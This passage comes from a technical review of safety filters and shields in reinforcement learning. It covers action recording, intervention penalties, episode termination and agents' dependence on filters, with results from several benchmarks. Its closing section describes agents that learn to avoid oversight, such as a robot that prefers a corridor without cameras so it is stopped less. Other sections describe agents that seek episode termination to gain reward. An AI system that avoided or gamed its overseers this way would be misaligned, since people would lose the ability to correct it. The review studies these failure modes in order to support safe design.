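An earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues does include PPO and SAC. They trained TD3, SAC, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions on a pendulum and a quadrotor, using ten random seeds each. Replacement did better on average than projection or masking. It also needed fewer interventions. When SAC recorded its proposed actions on the quadrotor, the filter changed 5% of the trained policy's actions under random replacement and 52% under projection.

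Averaged over the five algorithms, recording the proposed action with a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions during quadrotor training, for both replacement and projection. However, the results differed greatly between algorithms. The next table shows the mean reward of the trained quadrotor policies with the filter on and random replacement. Again, values closer to zero are better.

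| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed, penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous (on-policy) | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| PPO, discrete (on-policy) | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| TD3 (off-policy) | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| DQN (off-policy) | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| SAC (off-policy) | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

For the three off-policy algorithms, the choice of which action to record made almost no difference. For PPO, recording the executed action was the worst choice, and with discrete actions it roughly tripled the shortfall compared with recording the proposal. In that case, the filter still replaced 82% of the trained policy's actions, compared with 2% when PPO recorded its proposals. We would expect this if an on-policy learner attributes the results of its proposals to the substitute actions.

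Krasowski and colleagues report that recording the executed action helped during training with projection but hurt with replacement. They attribute this to replacement changing the action more, which makes the policy less likely to have chosen the substitute itself. In the trained quadrotor policies, though, this record helped projection only with the off-policy algorithms, and only slightly. TD3, for example, improved from −0.25 to −0.21. PPO did badly with it even under projection, and on the pendulum continuous PPO averaged −1.14, against about −0.07 with any of the other records.

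Krasowski and colleagues recommend penalising the agent when its action is replaced, where possible, and recording the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. Their evidence comes from two stabilisation tasks in which the goal lies well inside the safe set, so a penalty that keeps the agent away from the edge of the set also steers it towards the goal. The ranking could differ on a task whose best route runs along the edge, as it did for A2C on the obstacle task.

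### How each filter shifts exploration

Filters that block the same actions can still give the agent different experience, as noted earlier, and an example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the car is again at 10 m/s and 11 m from the wall, and its policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1. The filter blocks 84% of these proposals. If the best action is to brake at about 2 m/s², it matters how often the car tries something close to that:

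| Filter | What happens to blocked proposals | Steps that brake at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | All become coasting | 0.6% |
| Failsafe replacement | All become full braking | 0.6% |
| Masking | The policy draws only from allowed actions | 4% |
| Random replacement | Spread evenly between full braking and coasting | 17% |

The agent executes the best action almost 30 times as often under random replacement as under projection. An off-policy learner can learn directly from those trials if it records the executed actions, but not if it records its proposals, because it then credits "accelerate" with the reward from the random substitute. A learner that records proposals still learns that a blocked proposal is worth only the average of all allowed actions, which gives it a reason to prefer any allowed action that is better than average. Under projection, a blocked proposal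 is worth exactly as much as the action on the edge, so the learner has no such reason to stop proposing it. This may partly explain why random replacement needed fewer interventions in the benchmark.

Random replacement also has a drawback, because an agent that keeps proposing blocked actions keeps acting randomly no matter how much it has learned. Masking leaves the exploration strategy unchanged and only restricts it to a smaller range of actions.

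Projection can also leave fewer allowed actions on later steps. If the filter turns "accelerate" into "coast" at 11 m, full braking is the only allowed action one step later. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left very few allowed actions. They suggest projecting to a point inside the allowed set, at a distance from its boundary that the agent could learn.

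Restricting exploration often helps. In the same benchmark, filtered agents earned more reward than unfiltered ones early in training and converged at a similar speed or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to choose from. But unfiltered agents may sometimes learn more about how the machine behaves, because they see what the blocked actions do. That information matters most when the filter itself learns from the agent's experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield from new data during training. If the shield wrongly blocks a harmless action, the agent can get the data to correct the mistake only by trying that action, so it has to accept some risk and explore beyond what the shield currently allows.

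## Penalties for triggering the filter

While the filter is on, a blocked proposal receives the same reward as its substitute, so an agent that records its proposals has no reason to stop making it. To discourage such proposals, many designers subtract a penalty from the reward each time the filter intervenes. They may also want fewer interventions because the interventions themselves can cause problems. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sudden braking is uncomfortable for people, high torques strain a robot's hardware, and a robot can take a long time to recover from a full stop.

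### Constant and proportional penalties

A constant penalty charges the same amount β for every intervention:

r′ = r − β if the filter intervenes, and r otherwise.

A proportional penalty grows with the size of the correction:

r′ = r − α‖a_proposed − a_exec‖².

Some designers penalize the distance between the proposed and executed actions instead of its square, as in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. *CBF-RL* (2025) subtracts 1 − exp(−‖a_proposed − a_exec‖²/σ²) from the reward. This penalty never exceeds 1, so that one large correction cannot overwhelm the task reward.

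Take the car at 10 m/s and 11 m from the wall, where projection turns every proposal to accelerate into coasting. With α, β and σ all set to 1, the penalties are:

| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Constant | Distance | Squared distance | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |

Reducing the proposal from 3 to 2.9 leaves the constant penalty unchanged, so this penalty gives no direction to a policy that learns by small adjustments. The same change lowers the squared penalty by 0.59. But the squared penalty almost vanishes near the edge of the allowed set, so the agent can keep proposing actions slightly outside the set with almost no penalty. The capped penalty is instead weak far outside the set, where it is nearly flat.

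Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this slope can matter. They trained agents behind a filter to balance a pole on a cart. Four of ten runs never learned, scoring 8 to 32, while the others scored about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. A squared penalty with a weight of 0.3 gave the policy a slope to follow, and all four runs recovered fully. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly.

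The size of a correction is an unreliable measure of danger. If a failsafe filter wrongly blocks coasting on an open road and brakes at 5 m/s², the agent loses 25 points for a harmless proposal. When no action meets all the filter's conditions, the filter has to relax one, and the correction may then be small even though the machine is in danger. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) therefore combines three penalties: a capped one for the correction, one for how far the proposal breaks the filter's conditions, and one for how far the filter had to relax them.

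### How a penalty changes the best policy

With a constant penalty and no discounting, the agent maximises

J − β E[N],

where J is the expected return from the task and N is the number of interventions. The policy that is best for this sum need not be best for J.

Suppose route A earns 10, but the filter overrides any action the agent proposes at two points along it. Route B earns 8 with no interventions. With a penalty of β per intervention, route A is worth 10 − 2β, so the agent switches to route B once β exceeds 1. That may be what the designer wants if each intervention is a hard stop in traffic. But the penalty is the same if both interventions are false alarms, in which case the agent gives up 2 points for no gain in safety.

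A larger penalty can make the agent stop attempting a task. If the task earns 5 and requires three interventions, each with a penalty of β, completing it is worth 5 − 3β, while doing nothing earns 0. Once β exceeds about 1.67, the best policy is to do nothing. This agent looks like the robots that got stuck behind obstacles, but better proposals would not help here because the reward favours standing still.

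In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) produced this kind of avoidance in simulation. A supervisor stopped a spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The agent lost a point for each stop and had no other reward, so it learned to stay away from the ground. When they added an incentive to stay close to an earlier policy that had already learned something about landing, the agent landed successfully. The incentive didn't help when the earlier policy had learned only to avoid interventions, since that policy contained no further information about the task.

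A penalty need not cost anything if the agent can always propose the substitute action itself. It can then carry out exactly the same actions without triggering the filter, and the best penalised policy earns as much as the best unpenalised one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues rely on this argument when they say that filtering combined with a penalty should lead to an optimal, safe policy, though they add that training may not get there. The argument fails in at least three situations:

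- The substitute is something that the agent cannot choose, such as an emergency brake stronger than the one it controls.
- The filter reacts to information that the agent does not have, so the agent can't predict which proposals will pass.
- The policy is random. If it draws accelerations with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the limit is 0, it has to brake at 1 m/s² on average to keep blocked proposals down to 2.3%, even if coasting would earn the most.

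### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers can add some kinds of reward without changing which policy is best. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this holds for potential-based shaping, which gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step. When the learner adds up these amounts with discounting, all the intermediate potentials cancel. What remains after T steps is

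γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term goes to zero in a task that never ends, as long as Φ is bounded. In a task with finite episodes, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. In both cases, shaping changes the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

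Suppose a risky corner on route A has a potential of −4, the states before and after it have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent receives a penalty of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 when it enters the corner and a bonus of 4 when it leaves one step later, which is worth 3.6 after discounting. The penalty gives the agent an early warning about the corner, but the bonus cancels it, so route A's total return is unchanged.

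An intervention penalty cannot be potential-based. If the filter replaces "accelerate" with "coast", proposing either action leads to the same next state. A potential-based reward is therefore the same for both, but the penalty applies only to "accelerate". According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the converse of the 1999 theorem also holds: a reward that depends on transitions and preserves the best policies in every task must be potential-based, apart from a rescaling of the original reward.

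Potential-based shaping therefore cannot break a tie between a blocked action and the filter's substitute. A potential that depends on the action as well as the state could break the tie during training, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the learner must then subtract the potential from the final value estimates to be sure of keeping the same best policy. The same paper describes a 2022 method that shrinks the added reward to zero by the end of training. If the added reward were an intervention penalty, it would steer the agent early in training, but the agent would end up with the original objective and again be indifferent between the two actions. A designer who wants the agent to keep preferring fewer interventions has to change the objective.

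### When an intervention ends the episode

Some designers end the training episode when the filter intervenes, which sets all later reward to zero. If the agent would otherwise have earned V from then on, ending the episode is a hidden penalty of V, or a hidden bonus if V is negative.

Suppose the agent receives −1 per step, to encourage speed, and the goal is 20 steps away. Reaching the goal earns a total of −20, while triggering the filter on the first step ends the episode with −1. The agent learns to trigger the filter as soon as possible, unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 19 for triggering it or a bonus of more than 19 for reaching the goal. Changing the step reward to +1 doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then has a reason to avoid the goal and collect rewards for as long as it can.

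*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves avoids guaranteed termination when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are negative. Software can introduce the same bias unnoticed. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) found that common imitation-learning methods implicitly gave zero reward after an episode ended, and corrected this by learning a reward for the final state. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this bias in a three-state environment where the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. An unbiased learner should keep going when each step earns +1 and stop when each step earns −1.

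Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, end the episode on purpose. In their method, the learner treats an intervention as the end of the episode and receives −1. Every ordinary reward lies between 0 and 1, so termination can never pay. They prove that the learned policy earns at most

(1 + 1/(1 − γ)) P + ε

less than any chosen comparison policy. P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger the filter, and ε is the error left over from training. With γ = 0.99, the bracket equals 101: the visible penalty contributes 1, and the lost future contributes up to 100. If the comparison policy triggers the filter with a probability of 2%, the learned policy could earn about 2 points less, out of a possible 100. Their proof that the best policy never triggers the filter also requires an allowed alternative to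 every blocked action. Without one, the agent may accept the penalty because of what it earns on the way.

A gentler approach ends the episode only with some probability. *CaT* (2024), a method for training walking robots, makes this probability δ proportional to how badly the robot breaks a constraint and multiplies the reward by 1 − δ. The robot still has a chance to learn how to recover. But the sign of the reward matters here too, because the multiplication also shrinks negative rewards. With δ = 0.5, a reward of 1 falls to 0.5, but a reward of −1 rises to −0.5, so breaking the constraint improves it.

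Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) use this sensitivity to control how often the agent survives. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that adding a constant κ to every reward adds κ times the probability of survival to the objective, so an algorithm can adjust κ until the agent survives often enough. In an ordinary task that never ends, adding κ would not affect which policy is best.

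### Penalties and safe resets on a quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested a proportional penalty together with two other changes to training. The drone policies described earlier, which flew a figure of eight, earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the reference path. The path extended slightly beyond the position limits, so a policy could not follow it perfectly without triggering the filter. The three changes were:

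1. The filter corrected actions during training as well as afterwards, and the learner recorded its proposals.
2. The reward fell by α times the squared size of the correction.
3. Every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. If it could not find one, the software drew another starting state.

The safe resets matter because a state can satisfy every constraint and still make a violation unavoidable, as with the car 9 m from the wall. The researchers let episodes continue after a policy broke a constraint, because ending them had prevented unfiltered policies from learning.

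They trained every combination of the three changes five times and tested each policy from 100 safe starting states with the filter on. Filtering reduced constraint violations during training to almost none, especially with safe resets. Safe resets also made learning faster and raised the final score. The penalty made the drone's commands smoother and raised the score, but how much depended on the penalty's weight. All three changes together gave the highest score.

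The next table compares different weights in simulation. Its second row shows the best result for policies that trained without the filter and lost a fixed amount of reward whenever they broke a constraint.

| Training | Score, out of 250 | Sharpness of changes in the command | Training steps that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 200 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No changes, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 4.7 | 67% |
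| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 213 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

Weights (α) from 0.1 to 10 gave similar scores, given standard deviations of about 14 points. At α = 100, the policy flew very smoothly but scored hardly better than one trained with no changes. Results also depended on the size of the constraint penalty. The score fell to 199 with a penalty of 1, and training did not converge with larger penalties.

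The same trade-off was clearer on the real drone. Each policy flew the course five times. Raising α from 1 to 10 made the commands about a quarter less sharp and cut violations during training from 6.3% to 2.7% of steps, but the score fell from 316 to 306 out of 375. This is a real loss, since scores at each setting varied by only about 1 point between flights. Some violations remained during training because the filter's constraints were soft and the simulator added random disturbances.

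Training with filtering and safe resets needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a score of 200 in simulation. But each step took about five times as long with all three changes, so reaching that score took roughly twice as much computing time. Needing fewer steps matters more on a physical machine or in a slow simulator. In the simulator used for the real-drone policies, the filter added only about 13% to the time per step.

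### Replacing actions before a failsafe is needed

Thumm and colleagues had earlier found penalties hard to set, so they looked for an alternative. In a simulated task where a robot has to press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided the shield above all else and performed much worse. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so penalties of 0.1 could add up to 100 points.

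The shield checks several times during each of the policy's actions that the robot could still brake safely to a stop after one more short step. An action can therefore pass the first check but trigger an emergency stop halfway through. The two proposed methods look ahead to test the complete action followed by a stop. If the action fails this test, "proactive replacement" tries random actions until one passes, and "proactive projection" moves the robot's target to the farthest point it can reach safely in the intended direction. If neither finds an action, the robot takes a neutral one, and the shield still protects it.

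In four navigation tasks, with ten training runs each, projection greatly reduced emergency interventions and reduced return only slightly. Random replacement helped less because it often failed to find a safe action. In a simulation of a robot arm working near a person, both methods cut emergency interventions from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance there, and projection reduced it only slightly.

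These figures count emergency stops. Under the definition used here, changing an action in advance is also an intervention, so the methods replace abrupt interventions with earlier, milder ones. This is better for a person standing next to the arm, but it doesn't mean the policy proposes fewer unsafe actions.

### Setting the penalty automatically

Results can swing widely with the weight of the penalty, as Markgraf and colleagues found. Instead of choosing the weight, a designer can set a limit d on the average number of interventions per episode and let the software adjust the penalty λ after each one:

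λ ← max(0, λ + k(N − d)),

where k is a small positive constant. This is the Lagrangian method. If the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty rises, and if it stays below, the penalty falls.

With a limit of 1, the agent in the two-route example takes route A while λ is below 1. That causes two interventions, so λ rises until route B becomes better, and then λ falls. It settles around 1, and the agent takes each route about half the time. In the task that requires three interventions, λ stays near 1.67 and the agent completes the task in only a third of its episodes. The designer no longer has to convert interventions into points, but still has to know how many interventions the task requires.

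Thumm and colleagues compared their methods with a refined penalty that also responds to how fast the number of interventions changes. In the navigation tasks, agents trained with this penalty received less reward than those trained with proactive projection. In the robot-arm task, even exhaustive tuning produced no policy that both performed well and reduced interventions.

Another option is to limit the total penalty. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robot hands with human corrections, scales the penalty to the task reward and penalizes only the first few interventions in an episode. It spreads each penalty over the steps leading up to the intervention, with the largest share on the last step. In the route example, a penalty of 1.5 for the first intervention only would leave route A worth 8.5, still more than route B. The drawback is that later interventions carry no penalty.

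The designer can also penalize the filter instead of the agent. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a value function that estimates the total size of all future corrections, and the filter uses it to make small corrections early. In a simulated collision-avoidance task, this roughly halved the total size of the corrections over 100 new starting positions. The controller was fixed, so the experiment did not test what a learning agent would do. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the whole filter with a fixed penalty for each constraint violation and a penalty for corrections that is proportional to their size. If the corrections needed to prevent a violation carry a larger total penalty than the violation does, such a filter gets a higher reward by allowing the violation.

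### Keeping task and safety values separate

A penalty combines two questions in one number: how well an action serves the task, and whether it is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, keep them apart by training two policies. One maximises the task reward, and the other minimises the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. The shield blocks a proposal if following it with the safety policy would be too risky. The task policy then updates its value for that state and action towards

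r + γ max Q(s′, a′) if the action is allowed, and 0 if the shield blocks it.

The learner also updates the executed action with the reward it earned. A correction therefore lowers the value of the blocked proposal but not that of the route where it occurred. If the agent can choose the substitute actions itself, route A keeps its value of 10, and there is no weight to tune. In small simulated tasks, the agents met the required probability of staying safe in almost every case, more consistently than agents trained with penalties or limits on average cost. *ProSh* (2025) also estimates safety with a separate critic, which its shield uses to adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions before one is drawn.

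The zero in this rule causes the same problem as ending an episode early. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the task values converge to the optimal values under the shield only if all rewards are non-negative, which makes zero the lowest possible value. With a reward of −1 per step and 20 steps to the goal, the best allowed action has a value of −20, so a blocked action with a value of 0 looks better and the agent keeps proposing it. The designer can avoid this by giving blocked actions a value below any return the task can produce, or by leaving them out of the maximum, as masking does.

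## How agents perform when the filter is removed

Penalties can teach an agent to trigger the filter less often, but the agent may still be unable to manage without it. Dependence means that a policy needs the filter in order to act safely or complete its task. Hamilton and colleagues test for it by running the same finished policy with the filter on and with it off. If S is the share of test episodes in which the policy completes its task, the gap is

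D = S_on − S_off.

Designers also need to compare safety violations, because a policy may still finish its task without the filter while breaking the rules the filter enforced.

Even before the filter is removed, its log of interventions can be used to calculate an upper limit on how much the success rate will change. With the same starting state and random events, filtered and unfiltered runs are identical until the filter first intervenes. If the filter intervenes in 2% of episodes, removing it can change the success rate by at most 2 percentage points. A high intervention rate is less informative, because the policy might have succeeded without the filter.

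### What causes dependence

According to *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), robots that trained behind a filter collide without it partly because they lack experience of the situations it prevented. A car whose filter always brakes in time never gets too close to the wall, so its policy has no training data for that situation. Without the filter, a single late reaction can put the car there.

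Another cause is missing feedback. If the agent isn't penalized for proposing an unsafe action, it has no reason to prefer a safe one, as in the choice between left and right.

The backup controller may also be better at the task than the policy. Suppose the backup earns 1.0 per step, perhaps because it has better sensors, while the policy alone can earn at most 0.6. Over 100 steps, an agent that triggers the filter at every step earns 100 instead of 60. A penalty removes this incentive only if it exceeds 0.4 per intervention. Even a policy that could eventually match the backup may learn to rely on it, because early in training the policy might earn only 0.1 per step, and an agent that always hands over control gets little practice at the task.

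### 880 agents with and without a filter

In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest test of dependence on the filter. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training set-up. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions, and the algorithms were PPO (on-policy) and SAC (off-policy). The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The researchers tested each trained agent in 100 episodes.

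The table shows how often PPO agents docked in two dimensions. The filter here was a switching filter that simulates its backup.

| Training set-up | Docked with filter | Docked without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73% | 27% |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% |
| Filter | 92% | 34% |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 2% | 0% |

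Agents trained with the filter but no penalty docked in 92% of episodes when the filter was on and 34% when it was off. Without the filter, they broke the speed limit on about 84% of steps.

This gap does not prove that training with the filter made the agents depend on it, because agents trained without it also did much better with it on. The backup probably helped them by slowing the spacecraft. With the filter off, the agents trained without it did slightly worse than those trained with it. The agents that could dock reliably without the filter were those penalized for speeding during training.

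The intervention penalty worked less well, perhaps because it was so small. Filtered agents lost 0.001 points for each step on which the filter intervened, whereas unfiltered agents lost at least 0.1 for speeding. With about 108 interventions per episode, a filtered agent lost only about 0.11 points, compared with the 1 point it earned for docking.

The type of filter also mattered. The next table again shows PPO agents in two dimensions, all of which trained with a filter.

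| Filter | No penalty: with → without filter | Penalty: with → without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, safe set defined in advance | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% |
| Switching, simulated backup | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% |
| Projection, safe set defined in advance | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% |
| Projection, simulated backup | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% |

Hamilton and colleagues suggest that switching filters leave the agent more room to explore because they intervene only at the last moment. Judged by docking alone, the agents in the first row seem not to depend on the filter. But without it, the agents trained without a penalty exceeded the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps, on average. Those trained with a penalty did so on about one step in 565.

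In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty and the simulated-backup switching filter docked in 89% of episodes with the filter and 92% without it. They had almost stopped triggering the filter, so removing it made little difference. The PPO pendulum agents also rarely triggered the filter and did not depend on it, except when PPO recorded the executed action. In that case, the filter still intervened about 28 times per episode, and without it the average episode ended after 65 steps instead of 200.

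Dependence on the filter was more common with PPO than with SAC. But SAC, using rewards chosen for PPO, rarely learned to dock at all, so its success rate had little room to fall when the filter was removed.

### Why some agents become dependent and others do not

Hamilton and colleagues report that only some agents in the affected groups became dependent on the filter, even with the same training set-up. They attribute the difference to the random seed, which fixes the chance events in training. This is plausible when a blocked action and its substitute earn the same reward, because chance then determines which one the policy learns to propose.

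The published figures do not show how much the agents differed in docking success. The 34% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47, but that would be true whether every agent docked a third of the time or a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did. A designer therefore has to test the particular policy they plan to use, because an average over other agents, even with identical settings, could be badly misleading.

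### How far penalties help

Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to future work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied it in the simulated figure-of-eight flights described earlier, where the maximum score is 250:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
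| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The weight that gave the best score with the filter on produced a policy that could barely fly the course without it. Raising the weight to 10 hardly changed the score with the filter on, and turning the filter off no longer lowered the average score. Every policy still broke constraints without the filter, though less often at higher weights.

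*CBF-RL* reports a similar pattern for a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. A policy trained with a filter but no safety penalty succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 test environments with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A policy trained without a filter succeeded in 51.4% with it off, so in this case training with the filter did make the agent perform worse without it. Adding a safety penalty during filtered training raised the unfiltered success rate to 92.7%.

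The penalty accounted for most of the success. A policy trained with the penalty but no filter succeeded 91.9% of the time. Training with both had a clearer advantage when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, with a success rate of 91.7% against 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

Penalties helped less in the 2022 experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. The agents played a two-player version of the video game Snake, with rewards that encouraged them to take risks and cut off their opponent. The shield looked several moves ahead and blocked actions that made a collision too likely. Some agents received −100 in their updates for every blocked action, the same as for losing a game. The researchers then had each agent play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it:

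| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield, no feedback on blocked actions | 906 | 698 |
| Shield, −100 if collision risk exceeds 1% | 919 | 776 |
| Shield, −100 if collision risk exceeds 50% | 925 | 741 |

Telling the agent about blocked actions closed less than half of the gap to the agent that had trained without a shield. The researchers suggest that the feedback came too early. The agent was penalized for moves that might lead to a collision later, which may make the danger harder to learn than a penalty for the move that causes the crash. A penalty also supplies the missing feedback without giving the agent practice in the positions that follow an unsafe move. The table appears to show one trained agent per set-up, so differences as small as the one between 741 and 776 may be due to chance.

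### Supplying the missing experience

Gadipudi and colleagues tested both causes separately in November 2026. Three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles, using only what they could sense nearby. When SAC agents trained with a filter ran without it, they reached their goals every time, but in 98.3% of episodes at least one robot hit another robot or an obstacle.

The researchers replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for actions in its data. The data contained only executed actions, so the learner could not overvalue unsafe proposals that the filter had corrected. Collisions fell to 8.0% of episodes. But when the researchers put the same policy on 16 robots, every episode included a collision. The training data contained no near-collisions in crowded conditions.

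To fill this gap, they generated artificial states in which robots were about to hit something, and computed what the filter would do in each one. The policy then learned to imitate those actions. No robot, real or simulated, had to enter the dangerous states. With this addition, there were no collisions in 300 test episodes with three robots, but 7% of episodes with 16 robots had collisions.

For robots that control their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small imitation errors do not build up over time. If the policy never breaks the control barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh by more than ν, then h never falls below

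−ν/α.

With α = 2 per second and a safety margin of 0.1 m, the robots cannot collide as long as ν stays below 0.2 m/s. Robots with momentum can use up most of the margin between control steps, so the evidence for them is mainly experimental. In 17 of 18 real drone flights without a filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

The same experiments cast doubt on penalties as a general remedy. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained agents with the rewards from *CBF-RL*. The agents did well with one robot, but with three robots and four obstacles they collided in 44% of episodes and reached only 11% of their goals. In a crowded arena every route passes close to an obstacle or another robot, so the reward penalised every route. This comparison used SAC, whereas *CBF-RL* used PPO.

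### Withdrawing the filter during training

Another approach is to switch the filter off before training ends, so that the agent can learn from its own mistakes. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried this on six grid tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state. A shield masked unsafe actions for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either removed it at once or applied it with a probability p that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents kept learning throughout. These are the numbers of violations, averaged over the six tasks, for 5,000 episodes of training:

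| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

After gradual withdrawal, the agents also earned almost as much reward as those that kept the shield. This does not contradict the docking and Snake results, because those experiments turned the filter off after the policy had finished learning. They tested how the policy would behave immediately after losing the filter, while Carr and colleagues show that further training can repair a policy's dependence on it.

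The shield could also help more in their tasks, because rewards were rare and an agent that crashes early never finds them. In one task, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. The experience of reaching the goal remained useful after the shield was removed, which may explain why the agents committed half as many violations as agents that had never had a shield, even when the removal was sudden.

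The left-right example, in which the filter turns "right" (worth −100) into "left" (worth 1), shows how gradual withdrawal supplies the missing feedback. If the filter works with probability p, proposing "right" is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−100).

At p = 1, this equals 1 and the agent has no reason to prefer either action. At p = 0.99, it drops to −0.01, and "left" is clearly better, but one in every hundred proposals of "right" now causes the accident. The agent must have at least one accident to learn from it, however slowly the designer withdraws the filter. Gradual withdrawal is therefore suited to simulators, or to tasks where a violation is tolerable. Carr and colleagues recommend it for the second case, when a shield is stricter than necessary.

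### Keeping the filter and the policy together

The simplest way to handle an agent's dependence on the filter is to leave the filter on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that dependence is not a problem if the filter also runs after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to choose tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* also deploys its policy and filter together, and Oh and colleagues prove that this combination can perform as well as any safe policy if the filter is perfect.

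The experiments support this reply as long as the filter works. With the shield on, all four Snake agents won between 906 and 925 games, so depending on the shield did not hurt the performance of the three shielded agents. Adding a filter only after training can do more harm, as it did to the drone policy that had trained without one.

Keeping an agent with the filter it trained with does not make up for a bad filter. In three-dimensional docking, one of the projection filters that Hamilton and colleagues tested intervened on every step. Agents that had trained without a filter, but with a penalty for speeding, docked in 80% of episodes without a filter and 3% with this one. Agents that had trained with this filter docked in 3% of episodes with it on and none with it off.

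The reply also depends on the filter always being available. Suppose it stops working for one minute. A dependent policy that proposes an unsafe action every ten seconds will carry out six of them, while a policy that proposes one every ten hours has about a 1 in 600 chance of carrying out any. Both would have had the same perfect safety record until then, so the company cannot tell from the record which policy it has.

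A filter can become impractical when the agent moves to new hardware. *CBF-RL* trains humanoid robots to work without a filter because their onboard computing power is limited and their state estimates are noisy. For a team of 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per filter check, a third of the time between decisions. Their filter also needs every robot's position and proposed action, so a communication failure could disable it for the whole team. The policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication.

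Even while it is running, a filter may fail to protect a policy that depends on it when conditions change, as with the car that learned to approach walls at full speed and then drove onto ice. Designers who plan to keep the filter on can estimate this risk by testing the policy in simulation, once with the filter off and once with the filter using a deliberately inaccurate model.

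## Whether learners come to avoid being overridden

An agent that loses reward whenever a filter overrides it can reduce that loss by avoiding either danger or the filter. Suppose a delivery robot has to stop whenever a corridor's cameras show a person nearby. In an equally crowded corridor without cameras, the robot loses no time to stops, so training will favour that route. This can happen even if the robot has no concept of supervision, because the unsupervised route earns more reward.

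### How interruptions bias learning

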